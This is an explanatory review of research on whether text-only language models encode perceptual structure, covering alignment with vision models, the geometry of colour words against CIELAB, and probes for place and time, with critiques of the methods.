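GPT-J gets coarser information from BEIT, an image encoder trained without labels. When GPT-J misnamed an animal using BEIT's features, its answer was about as closely related to the correct animal as its wrong answers were with the other two encoders. BEIT's features group animals by traits such as having flippers or living in water, though habitat is partly visible in an image's background. On questions about images, BEIT's features lowered GPT-J's accuracy with four worked examples in the prompt, from 37.0 per cent with no image to 31.7 per cent.

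This test is easier in one respect than the one on unseen categories, because the linear map was trained on about three million captioned pictures, which probably included many of the same animals with their names.

### Rotating one space onto another

An ordinary linear map can stretch and squash a space to make it fit. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, allowed only a rotation or reflection, which leaves all distances as they were. If A holds the image vectors for a set of concepts and B the word vectors, Procrustes analysis finds the matrix R that minimises

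‖RA − B‖, subject to RᵀR = I

The condition on the right rules out stretching. The researchers made one image vector per concept by averaging over at least a hundred photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by noun. They made one word vector per concept by averaging hidden states over Wikipedia sentences containing its name. They fitted the rotation on 70 per cent of the concepts, applied it to the rest, and looked for the correct name among the nearest of 79,059 candidates.

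For the best pair of models, the right name was among the nearest hundred 64.1 per cent of the time, among the nearest ten about a third of the time, and first about one time in twenty. Random retrieval puts it in the nearest hundred 0.15 per cent of the time, and retrieval using only word length and frequency does so 0.6 per cent of the time. Within each family, larger language models did better, with no sign of levelling off.

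The best vision model here was a ResNet trained on class labels, so the earlier worry about labels applies. But the study also included MAE, which learns without labels by filling in missing patches of images. With the same language model, the right name was in the top hundred for 54 to 57 per cent of concepts using MAE and 58 to 71 per cent using the ResNet, depending on how much a concept's photographs varied. Li and colleagues consider MAE their strongest evidence, and it suggests that most of the agreement remains when the vision model is trained without labels.

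The comparison still depends on labels, however, because it averages a hundred photographs that people filed under the same noun. Averaging removes nearly everything that distinguishes one palm tree from another, so the method compares only categories, and only roughly. Li and colleagues themselves describe a neighbourhood of a hundred words as a coarse semantic class. For images of a royal palm, the neighbours included "palm tree" and "coconut palm", but also "palazzo" and "paladins", which share only some spelling with "palm".

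The paper also considers a variant of Bender and Koller's thought experiment, in which a model has large collections of text and photographs but nothing linking the two. Li and colleagues argue that similar geometry would be enough to link them. Their rotation worked well above chance with only 297 matched pairs. But they also tried methods that use no pairs, which is the situation Bender and Koller described, and all of them failed.

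### Counting shared neighbours

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest that as networks grow larger and train on more data and more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whether the training data are images or text. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things, which correspond to images and captions in the hypothesis.

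Their measure needs no probe and no map. Take n captioned images and find each image's k nearest neighbours according to a vision model. Do the same for the captions with a language model, and count how many neighbours the two lists share:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

An invented case with six items and k = 2:

| Item | Nearest by image | Nearest by caption | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
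| lemon | lime, tennis ball | lime, banana | 1 of 2 |
| lime | lemon, tennis ball | lemon, banana | 1 of 2 |
| banana | lemon, lime | lemon, lime | 2 of 2 |
| tennis ball | lemon, lime | racket, net | 0 of 2 |
| racket | net, tennis ball | net, tennis ball | 2 of 2 |
| net | racket, tennis ball | racket, tennis ball | 2 of 2 |

Eight of the twelve neighbours match, so the score is 0.67. Two random lists would score k/(n − 1) = 0.4, which is high because there are so few items.

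Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia, with k = 10. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of vision models. The highest score was 0.16, which means an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether this is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain. More detailed captions raised the score, which makes sense if the caption limits how much a language model has to go on.

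### Re-tests of 2026

Much of the later debate is about what the score measures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which larger models can look more aligned without being so. First, wider models produce vectors with more dimensions, and with a fixed number of samples, many similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions even if the two sets of vectors are unrelated. This affects RSA, but it affects neighbour counting much less. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to match well by luck. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 48-layer models give 2,304.

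Gröger and colleagues correct the scores by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match their images, then repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They count only the amount by which a score exceeds those from shuffled data. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole space at once. Measures of which items are neighbours still showed agreement between models, but measures of how far away those neighbours are did not. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge only on which items are near each other.

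Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think even this is too generous. With only 1,024 items to choose from, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest one per cent, and two models may pick the same neighbour because nothing better is available. If the item is a photograph of a car and the collection holds only one other car, both models will find it. With millions of items, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make.

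In one test, the 1,024 items remained the queries, but the models searched much larger collections for their neighbours. With k = 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection reached 15 million. That is far above chance, which is below one in a million, but it means the two models shared fewer than 0.1 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure still worked at that scale. The score for image and text stayed stable when k was always set to one per cent of the collection.

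Ilharco and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method, where BERT did well on the kind of object but poorly on the particular one. The pattern also limits how much support Gröger and colleagues can draw from their results on neighbours, since their neighbourhoods covered about one per cent of the data too. The original 1,024 pairs are still popular, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses them to compare 204 pairs of models.

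Short captions could explain weak agreement between language and vision models, since they can leave out visual details such as a car's angle. Koepke and colleagues therefore had a multimodal model write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved with caption length but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. Measured by RSA over all the images, agreement between language and vision models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the level found between two vision models.

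One of their results fits the "coarse only" reading less well. Within a single ImageNet class, language and vision models agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as vision models agreed with each other, a higher share than for the images as a whole. The two shares are hard to compare because they are relative to different ceilings, but given a long enough description, language models apparently carry some information about which of two spaniels looks more like a third. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) likewise concludes that the shared structure reflects subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

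Researchers also dispute whether better language models are still becoming more aligned with image models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original data. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the trend from Huh and colleagues' models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued when they used two measures closer to plain text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend holds for newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative. Both findings may be right, since Koepke and colleagues checked the trend on the original Wikipedia captions, which are often terse. Even on the more favourable account, text-only and image-only models agree with each other much less than models of the same kind do.

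The evidence is much weaker than the hypothesis. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) order possible kinds of agreement from weak to strong. The claimed convergence is at the top of this ordering, while the overlap of neighbours that supports it is near the bottom. Stronger agreement wouldn't settle everything either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to show that models represent reality. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and two models could agree because they both reflect those choices.

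### Asking a model to imagine seeing

The studies so far used a model's hidden states for a text without trying to change them. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested whether a prompt could bring them closer to those of a vision model. (Isola and Cheung also worked on the Platonic hypothesis.) They gave Qwen3, a family of text-only models, a caption and one of three prompts. One prompt asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described, another asked it to imagine hearing it, and the third mentioned neither sense. The model then wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its hidden states over those tokens and all layers.

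They compared the resulting neighbours with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, and BEATs, a model trained only on sounds, again by counting shared neighbours. The comparison used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and 975 captioned recordings. Just letting the language model continue the caption raised its alignment with both. For the largest language model, the "see" prompt raised alignment with DINOv2 further and lowered it with BEATs, and the "hear" prompt did the reverse.

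Wang and colleagues plot these gains but don't tabulate them. The practical effect they quantify is small. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about images from written captions alone, asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14, or about 55 more correct answers out of 2,334. They also found that hidden states from the two sensory prompts are easy to tell apart, with an AUROC of 0.97 for the largest model on the Wikipedia captions. This is unsurprising because one prompt produces text about sights and the other produces text about sounds.

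The gain depends on what the model writes. Adding a sensory cue made alignment worse when the hidden states came from the prompt and caption alone, before any new text. Rewriting the generated text without its sensory words lowered alignment. Adding ten random visual words to a caption also lowered it, so the details have to suit the scene. For example, one caption was about nasi goreng Pattaya, a Thai dish of fried rice in an omelette. Without a cue, the model wrote about where people eat it, and the nearest captions included ones about a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the "see" prompt, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimp, and the nearest captions were about other plates of food.

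The model could evidently describe the dish fairly well, even though its hidden states grouped the dish by geography when it wrote without a cue. A low alignment score for a caption is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the visual information. The cue can also make the grouping worse when the model knows little about the subject. One caption, "MOLA map of Suess", refers to a map of part of Mars. Without a cue, the model explained the Mars instrument, and the caption's neighbours were other pictures of Mars. When asked to imagine seeing the map, the model speculated about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the Mars pictures were no longer among the neighbours.

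## Do text-only models encode how colours are arranged?

Comparing a text-only model with an image model relies on a second neural network, which may have learned from labels. For colour, the text-only model can be compared with human vision instead. Scientists have measured how different pairs of colours look to people, and the results fit into a three-dimensional space. If a text-only model has learned something about how the world looks, its vectors for "red", "orange" and "blue" should be arranged roughly as those colours are in that space.

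### A map of colour differences

The usual reference is CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. It gives every colour three coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second coordinate, a*, runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and b* runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). The commission wanted equal distances to correspond to equal visible differences, so the difference between two colours is roughly the straight-line distance between their points:

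ΔE = √[(L₁ − L₂)² + (a₁ − a₂)² + (b₁ − b₂)²]

Two reds at (50, 60, 40) and (53, 64, 40) in CIELAB are 5 units apart, about twice the smallest difference people can see under controlled conditions (around 2.3). CIELAB distances don't always match the differences people perceive, particularly among blues, and they work best for small differences. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, point out that people also sort colours into overlapping categories, so a very dark red may count as partly red and partly black. Comparing distances doesn't test for this overlap.

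The colours usually come from a set of 330 Munsell chips, which are standard colour samples. They cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral chips from black through grey to white. As *Delving Deeper Into Color Space* notes, every chip with a hue has the highest saturation available for that hue and lightness. The set therefore provides little evidence about the difference between vivid and dull colours.

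To connect the chips to words, researchers need to know what people call them. In *The color lexicon of American English*, Lindsey and Brown (2014) asked 51 speakers to name each of the 330 chips with any single word they liked. The speakers used 122 different words, including the eleven basic colour terms of English (black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, brown, pink, orange, purple and grey) and others such as "teal" and "peach". From these names, a researcher can work out which region of CIELAB each common word covers.

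### Eighteen colour words

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues used these names to test BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, a model that learns to spot words another network has swapped in. They kept the 18 terms that speakers used most often, the eleven basic terms plus maroon, peach, olive, turquoise, violet, lavender and aqua. They placed each term in CIELAB at the average position of the chips that speakers had given that name.

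They extracted a vector for each term in three ways. First, they gave the model the term on its own. Second, they averaged the term's hidden states over sentences picked at random from the web. Those sentences differ from colour to colour, so third, they averaged over 366 template sentences per term, such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt". They used the same objects for every colour and chose ones that plausibly come in many colours.

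The first test, RSA, compared two tables. One held the similarity of every two term vectors, and the other held the similarity of every two colours, which the researchers computed from their distance d as exp(−0.001 d²). This formula makes all very different colours about equally dissimilar, but that doesn't affect the result, because the score, Kendall's τ, depends only on the order of the similarities. Kendall's τ is the share of comparisons in which both tables put two similarities in the same order, minus the share in which they don't. A τ of 0.24 therefore means 62 per cent agreement and 38 per cent disagreement.

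The second test was a linear probe that predicted a chip's three CIELAB coordinates. The control task used the same coordinates shuffled among the chips. Selectivity was the share of variance the probe explained on the real task minus the share it explained on the control task.

The two kinds of baseline were fastText, a static word embedding, and plain co-occurrence counts, in which a term's vector records how much more often than chance each word in the vocabulary appears within one, two or three words of it.

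| Source of the term vectors | RSA, best layer | RSA, mean over layers | Selectivity, best layer | Selectivity, mean over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, term alone | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| BERT, templates | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, templates | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 | – |
| Co-occurrence, one word either side | 0.14 | – | 0.72 | – |
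| Co-occurrence, two words | 0.11 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Co-occurrence, three words | 0.17 | – | 0.71 | – |

With only 18 terms, the correlations for BERT and ELECTRA in sentences, for fastText and for the widest co-occurrence count were all significantly above zero. When the researchers shuffled the terms' positions in CIELAB, none of the correlations was significant. Text alone therefore provides some information about how colours are arranged.

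The evidence that BERT's layers capture the arrangement of colours better than static embeddings is much weaker. Abdou and colleagues write that pretrained language models capture it markedly better than simple models do, which is true when the comparison is with co-occurrence counts. But BERT in template sentences beat fastText by only 0.01, and BERT's score was the best of 24 layers, whereas fastText has one vector per word. BERT's average across layers, 0.19, was below fastText's score. The significance tests compare each score with zero, not with fastText's score. Colour similarity is therefore decodable from BERT, but this experiment doesn't show that BERT encodes it beyond what a static embedding offers.

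Larger models scored higher. The best layer of a four-layer BERT reached 0.08, and that of the standard twelve-layer version reached 0.16, still below fastText's score. Having more layers to pick from can't explain the whole trend, because the mean over layers also rose, from 0.04 to 0.09 and then to 0.19 for the largest BERT.

The agreement was also coarse. For both BERT and CIELAB, the terms nearest to "violet" included purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the furthest included aqua, olive, black and grey, but the order within each group didn't consistently match. Ilharco and colleagues' probe for image patches was coarse in the same way. In a preliminary test, two models that had also trained on images or video, VisualBERT and VideoBERT, did about as well as the text-only models. Either the visual training added little to what those models had learned about colour words, or the measure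 is too coarse to detect what it added.

### Why random vectors could pass the linear test

The selectivity scores look far more impressive than the correlations, but the method creates a problem with them that Abdou and colleagues don't discuss. The probe predicts the colour of a chip, and a language model has no vector for a chip. The researchers therefore gave each chip an average of the colour terms' vectors, weighted by how many speakers had used each term for it. If half the speakers called a chip "red" and half "orange", its vector was halfway between the vectors for those two terms.

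Those weights come from people who were looking at the chip. They carry a great deal of information about its colour, whatever the term vectors contain. In this invented example, the vectors are arbitrary and the target is yellowness, the b* coordinate:

| Term | Arbitrary vector | Typical yellowness |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 0, 2) | 30 |
| orange | (0, 3, 1) | 60 |
| yellow | (2, 1, 0) | 80 |

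A linear probe with weights 30, 20 and 0 gets all three terms right. For "yellow", it predicts 2 × 30 + 1 × 20 = 80. The chip that speakers split between "red" and "orange" has the vector (0.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the probe predicts 15 + 30 + 0 = 45. This is a reasonable value for a reddish orange, and it comes entirely from how speakers named the chip.

The same holds at full size. Let P be a table with a row for each chip and a column for each of the 18 terms, containing the share of speakers who used that term. Let V hold the 18 term vectors, one per row. The chip vectors are then X = PV, and a linear probe with weights W predicts

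XW = (PV)W = P(VW)

VW is a table that assigns three coordinates to each term. If none of the 18 vectors is a weighted sum of the others, which is practically certain for random vectors with hundreds of numbers each, W can be chosen to make VW any such table. The best possible prediction is therefore the best that anyone could make from the naming shares P. It does not depend on V, so swapping the vectors of "red" and "blue" would not change it.

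Testing the probe on unseen chips doesn't help, because speakers named those chips with the same 18 words. The control task doesn't help either, because shuffling the coordinates destroys the match between a chip's names and its colour, so the probe fails with any vectors, even random ones. Random vectors would therefore do well on the real task and badly on the control, giving them high selectivity. A suitable control would keep each chip's names and colour but replace the term vectors with random ones, or shuffle them among the terms.

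However, Abdou and colleagues used lasso regression, which penalises large weights, so the probe can't use every possible W without penalty. Vectors that already place similar colours close together may need smaller weights and so get a better score. The term vectors do seem to matter a little, since ELECTRA's mean selectivity was 0.64 for terms on their own and 0.76 in templates. A short computation could show how well random vectors would do under the same penalty.

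The published numbers fit the objection well. Every best-layer selectivity in the table lies between 0.70 and 0.78, even for two-word co-occurrence counts. For BERT with terms on their own, the average selectivity was 0.73, although the average correlation in the RSA test was only 0.01, which means its similarities were almost unrelated to colour. Blends of 18 vectors can't span more than 18 dimensions in any model, so they would occupy a small subspace whether or not the model encoded colour. The paper nevertheless reports that 30 to 40 dimensions of the hidden states are enough to explain about 0.7 of the variance in the chips' coordinates, and treats this as a sign that colour occupies a small subspace.

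The objection doesn't apply to RSA, which uses one vector per term and never blends them. Speakers' choices of names determine where "red" lies in CIELAB but don't affect its vector. RSA also fits nothing to the colours, so random vectors would score about zero. The real evidence from this study is therefore the correlations of around 0.2, not the selectivities of around 0.75.

### Warm colours and fixed phrases

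Abdou and colleagues also found that the models' representations of warm colours such as red, orange and yellow matched CIELAB better on average than those of cool colours such as green and blue. They connected this with a 2017 study by Gibson and colleagues, which found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently. That study suggested that the objects people care about tend to be warm in colour, while backgrounds tend to be cool. Perhaps the way people write about warm colours gives models more information about them.

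To measure efficiency for a chip c, the researchers used the surprisal of a listener who hears the name w and has to guess the chip:

S(c) = Σ_w P(w | c) · log [1 / P(c | w)]

If everyone uses "green" for the same 80 chips, a listener has one chance in 80 of guessing which one is meant, and the surprisal is log₂ 80 = 6.3 bits. For a word that covers only ten chips, it is 3.3 bits. The linear probe ranked the right colour lower for chips with higher surprisal, but the correlations were weak (0.12 to 0.17).

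Blending the term vectors could produce this result without any contribution from the language model. If everyone calls 80 chips "green", all 80 have the same blended vector, so the probe must give the same prediction for all of them. "Green" covers a large part of colour space and "yellow" a small part, as Igali and Shamoi also note, so a probe built on naming shares should predict yellow chips better. The warm-colour result in the RSA test doesn't have this flaw, but it rests on 18 words, and "violet" and "purple" were also among the best aligned.

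The researchers then asked which features of a term's use in text predict its RSA score. Terms scored higher if they modified a wider variety of words and if they appeared more often as adjectives attached directly to a noun. Terms that appeared more often in sentences of the form "the banana is yellow" did not score higher, although such sentences might be expected to teach a model about colours.

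They also report that terms in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", match CIELAB less well, presumably because such phrases don't describe a colour. This finding is harder to assess because they measure fixedness with an entropy that, by their own definition, is low for a word that appears with only a few other words. The coefficient for this entropy was negative, which would mean terms in fixed phrases match better, unless they reversed the scale.

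### Names that people invent

Single words like "red" are the easiest case, because speakers largely agree about them. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) collected 953,522 pairs of a colour and an English name from a website where anyone can name a colour. The names are up to five words long and include "red pine brown", "mysterious skyscape" and "mathematically perfect purple". They scored each name for concreteness, using published word ratings, and for subjectivity, using a rule-based program.

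The models were BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with fastText as the baseline. Each colour name had its own vector, which avoids the blending problem. Loyola and colleagues measured alignment with a linear map and RSA, as in the earlier study, and added a method based on optimal transport, which searches for the matching between names and colours that best preserves the similarities within each set. Alignment was generally low and fell as names became more subjective. FastText again performed about as well as the language models. They suggest that it may handle unusual names better because it builds its vectors from short sequences of letters.

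They conclude that a model may need grounding for such names. A simpler explanation is that many of the names don't determine a colour. One user of the website chose the colour for "mysterious skyscape", and another person could easily have chosen a different one. The study didn't test how well people can guess the colour from the name, so it doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to the models.

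Whether a name contained a colour word made little difference. A linear map from BERT's vectors scored 0.401 on the roughly 390,000 names that did and 0.381 on the rest. With hundreds of thousands of examples, the map can learn that names with "moss" go with greens, so a good score on names without colour words doesn't show that BERT had already grouped moss with green things. Alignment also depended on how the researchers grouped the names. Among yellows, it was 0.81 for names about the sun, 0.74 for names about bananas and 0.53 for names about taxis, but 0.45 for all three groups combined.

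In a second experiment, the models were given several completed examples and then had to fill the gap in sentences such as "rotten meat red is ___ than ripe red pepper". The right answer (here "darker") came from an existing dataset of colour comparisons, which the researchers matched to the names by colour. There were 81 possible comparatives. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a right answer ranked first, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on. The score on the sample of yellows was 0.68, and the models did about equally well on subjective and plain names.

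Loyola and colleagues take this as a sign that the models retain some perceptual structure but can't translate it into colour coordinates. However, they give no score for a model that always answers with the most common comparative, or for one that sees the worked examples but not the two colour names. Either baseline would also be unaffected by how subjective the names are. The experiment covers only older models. ChatGPT and Llama 2 produced comparatives that weren't on the list, such as "similar in lightness", so the researchers left them for later work.

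### Colour from layer to layer

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo returned to the question with newer models in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (October 2026). They tested five text-only models with two to nine billion parameters, and PaliGemma2, which was also trained on images. Their main dataset, from a naming study in ten languages, contained 8,521 plain descriptions such as "dark green" and its equivalents. A second dataset contained 21,364 fanciful names in six languages, such as "garden's darkest night".

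They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each description, at every layer, and compared the results with CIELAB using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Like RSA, CKA compares two tables of similarities, but it uses the actual values, not just their order. A distance d first becomes a similarity

k = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance in that space. Identical items get 1, items at the median distance get 0.61, and distant items get close to 0. The next step, centring, subtracts the mean of each row and the mean of each column from every entry and adds back the overall mean. Without it, two spaces could seem to agree just because everything in both is fairly similar to everything else. If K and L are the centred tables, then

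CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / [√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²)]

The CKA score is 1 when one table is a rescaled copy of the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. The three invented colours used to illustrate RSA, which had a correlation of 0.99, also have a CKA score above 0.99. Loyola and colleagues cite studies showing that CKA can disagree with other measures and can change when a network's behaviour doesn't, so they use it to compare layers and don't treat its values as absolute measures of perceptual structure.

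The size of a sample affects CKA, so the researchers drew 122 English descriptions at random, to match a set of 122 Munsell chips, and repeated this five times:

| Model | CKA with CIELAB, best layer | Which layer was best (mean) | CKA with CIELAB, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.257 | 1.0 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.254 | 4.4 | 0.169 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.240 | 0.0 | 0.140 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 | 0.0 | 0.103 |
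| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 | 0.0 | 0.079 |

Even the best scores are modest, and between a third and two thirds of the alignment is lost by the last layer. The last-layer scores are probably still too high, since they ranged from 0.08 to 0.17 with 122 descriptions but only from 0.02 to 0.10 with samples of up to 1,000. Gröger and colleagues found the same kind of inflation in image and text models.

Loyola and colleagues describe a window in the early to intermediate layers where perceptual structure appears before it collapses. But for three of their five models, the best layer was layer 0 in every sample. Layer 0 is the table of token vectors, before attention has mixed in any context. This suggests that colour structure in these models is strongest in the static vectors and that the later layers only reduce it. This agrees with the earlier results for fastText, which did about as well as BERT's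 best layer.

The layer where the colour wheel is clearest changes with the kind of prompt. Singh and Chopra (2026) studied colour, pitch, taste and emotion in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, and found the clearest colour wheel in early-middle layers. They gave the models hex codes such as #9B081A instead of colour names. No single token of a hex code stands for a colour, so the model has to combine several tokens before it can represent the colour.

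Loyola and colleagues attribute the decline to the training objective, because the last layers have to predict the next word and perceptual similarity is of limited use for that. They also report that alignment is higher in layers whose variation is spread over more dimensions, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.99, and suggest that compression in the late layers destroys the geometry. However, two quantities that both fall with depth will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The decline also occurs in image models. Igali and Shamoi tested eleven image encoders on pictures of the 330 Munsell chips, and in nine of the eleven, agreement with human colour categories fell towards the output. A low score at the last layer is therefore weak evidence that a model never had access to how colours look.

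### Basic terms and shared words

The alignment depended heavily on wording. The best-layer CKA was between 0.31 and 0.41 when an English description contained one of the eleven basic colour terms, as "bright red" does, and between 0.07 and 0.10 when it did not, as with "dull teal". Loyola and colleagues infer that perceptual structure emerges mainly when language names a standard category.

Repeated words could account for much of this difference, which the paper doesn't consider. "Bright green" and "dark green" share a token, so their averaged vectors are similar at layer 0 whatever the vector for "green" contains, and the colours they describe are fairly close in CIELAB. A model with a random vector for each word would therefore show some alignment on descriptions that keep repeating eleven colour words, and much less on descriptions that rarely share a word. The paper reports that random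 baselines score near zero, but a baseline can detect this effect only if it assigns random vectors to words rather than to whole descriptions. RSA on single terms avoids this problem, so the smaller, older experiment is cleaner evidence on whether "green" itself lies closer to "blue" than to "red".

This would also explain why a colour word made little difference in the 2023 study but a large one in the 2026 study. Loyola and colleagues, in the earlier study, trained a linear map, which could learn where "moss" and "banana" belong. CKA involves no training, so unusual words help only if they are already in the right place in the model's representations.

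### Does the alignment predict performance?

If the geometry matters, probes should do better on colour tasks at layers with higher perceptual alignment. Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on six colour tasks. The best result was 96.7 per cent accuracy at telling warm colours from cool ones, from a probe on layer 6 of Mistral-7B. They say perceptual alignment peaks exactly there, but in their tables Mistral's alignment peaks at layer 0. Llama's best accuracy was at layer 4 and Qwen's at layer 2, and both models' alignment also peaked at layer 0.

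The paper's main statistic is a correlation of 0.70 between alignment and warm–cool accuracy across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with p = 0.035. For a correlation of that size, the p-value implies that only about nine layers were compared, and neighbouring layers are too similar to count as independent. The researchers computed 120 such correlations, using four measures of alignment, five tasks and six combinations of model and dataset. Only 15 (12.5 per cent) were significant, and chance alone would give about six at the usual threshold. There may be a relationship, but the average strength was 0.38, well below 0.70. Calling alignment "functionally predictive" on this basis is an overstatement.

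The high accuracy shows only that a probe can decode warmth. A probe can learn from thousands of examples that "red" and "orange" go with one answer and "blue" with the other, and the paper compares its accuracy with chance (50 per cent), not with a classifier that sees only the words. None of the six tasks tests whether the language model uses the geometry when it writes about colours.

### Agreement between languages

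The last comparison is between languages and doesn't use CIELAB. For a set of colours with names in two languages, such as English and Spanish, the researchers built a similarity table from the names in each language and computed the CKA between the two tables. If "red" is close to "orange" in the English table, "rojo" should be close to "naranja" in the Spanish one. The average over language pairs was 0.56 to 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. The decline wasn't always steady. In Gemma-2-9B, the average dropped to 0.13 halfway through the model and then recovered to 0.47.

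These scores are much higher than the alignment with CIELAB. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models have learned a geometry of colour language that is partly shared across languages and only weakly perceptual. They think it reflects how people use colour words in text, which is similar across languages, rather than how colours look. They present this as a warning about the Platonic hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, because representations can converge on something common to all languages without converging on the world.

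The warning is reasonable, but the gap between the two sets of scores probably overstates it. Languages share spellings and borrow words (one of the Portuguese descriptions is "navy"), which raises agreement at layer 0 for reasons unrelated to colour. A name is also much vaguer than a point in CIELAB. "Dark green" covers many visibly different colours, so even an ideal reader of the descriptions couldn't reproduce the distances exactly. "Verde oscuro" is vague in nearly the same way, so vagueness lowers the score against CIELAB but hardly affects the score between languages. To measure this effect, researchers could ask people to judge the similarity of the colours from the names alone, and use their agreement with CIELAB as the ceiling for the models.

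## Can place, time, pitch and taste be read from hidden states?

Places and dates give a probe tens of thousands of exact targets, such as Lisbon's latitude or the year Cleopatra died, whereas people can disagree about which green "dark green" means. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used these targets to test whether the hidden states of Llama-2, a family of text-only models, encode locations and dates.

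### Coordinates from a name

Three of their datasets list places with a latitude and longitude: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The other three list 37,539 historical figures with their year of death, 31,321 songs, films and books with their release date, and 28,389 *New York Times* headlines with their publication date. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the model and took the hidden state at its last token. They then fitted a ridge regression, which is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights:

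minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is one hidden state, Y contains the true coordinates or dates, W contains the probe's weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The scores below are R² on names left out of the probe's training, with hidden states taken from a layer 60 per cent of the way through each model.

| Model | World | United States | New York | Figures | Songs, films, books | Headlines |
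|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.799 | 0.219 | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.237 | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.864 | 0.359 | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |

Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, whereas the match between colour words and human vision weakened towards the output. A nonlinear probe scored barely higher than a linear one (0.926 for world places in the largest model). Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score.

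Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a probe could score well even if the model contains no map. Suppose the hidden state has one direction for "in Portugal" and another for "in Norway". A probe can give the first a weight of 39 and the second 61, and so predict a reasonable latitude for every Portuguese and Norwegian town. The model would then represent only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training labels.

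Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured proximity error, which for each place is the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error on a country's places was 0.071 when the training data included other places in that country and 0.164 when it did not. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right direction from the rest but at the wrong distance. For New York boroughs, the error rose from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model's hidden states could also have directions that represent larger regions, such as Scandinavia.

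### The same names without a network

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) reran the tests on world places and historical figures with static embeddings. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name. On the full datasets, it reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, compared with 0.87 and 0.78 for Llama-2-7B.

Word co-occurrence therefore contains much of the geographic information. The vectors of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", while those of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can estimate longitude by combining many such weak associations.

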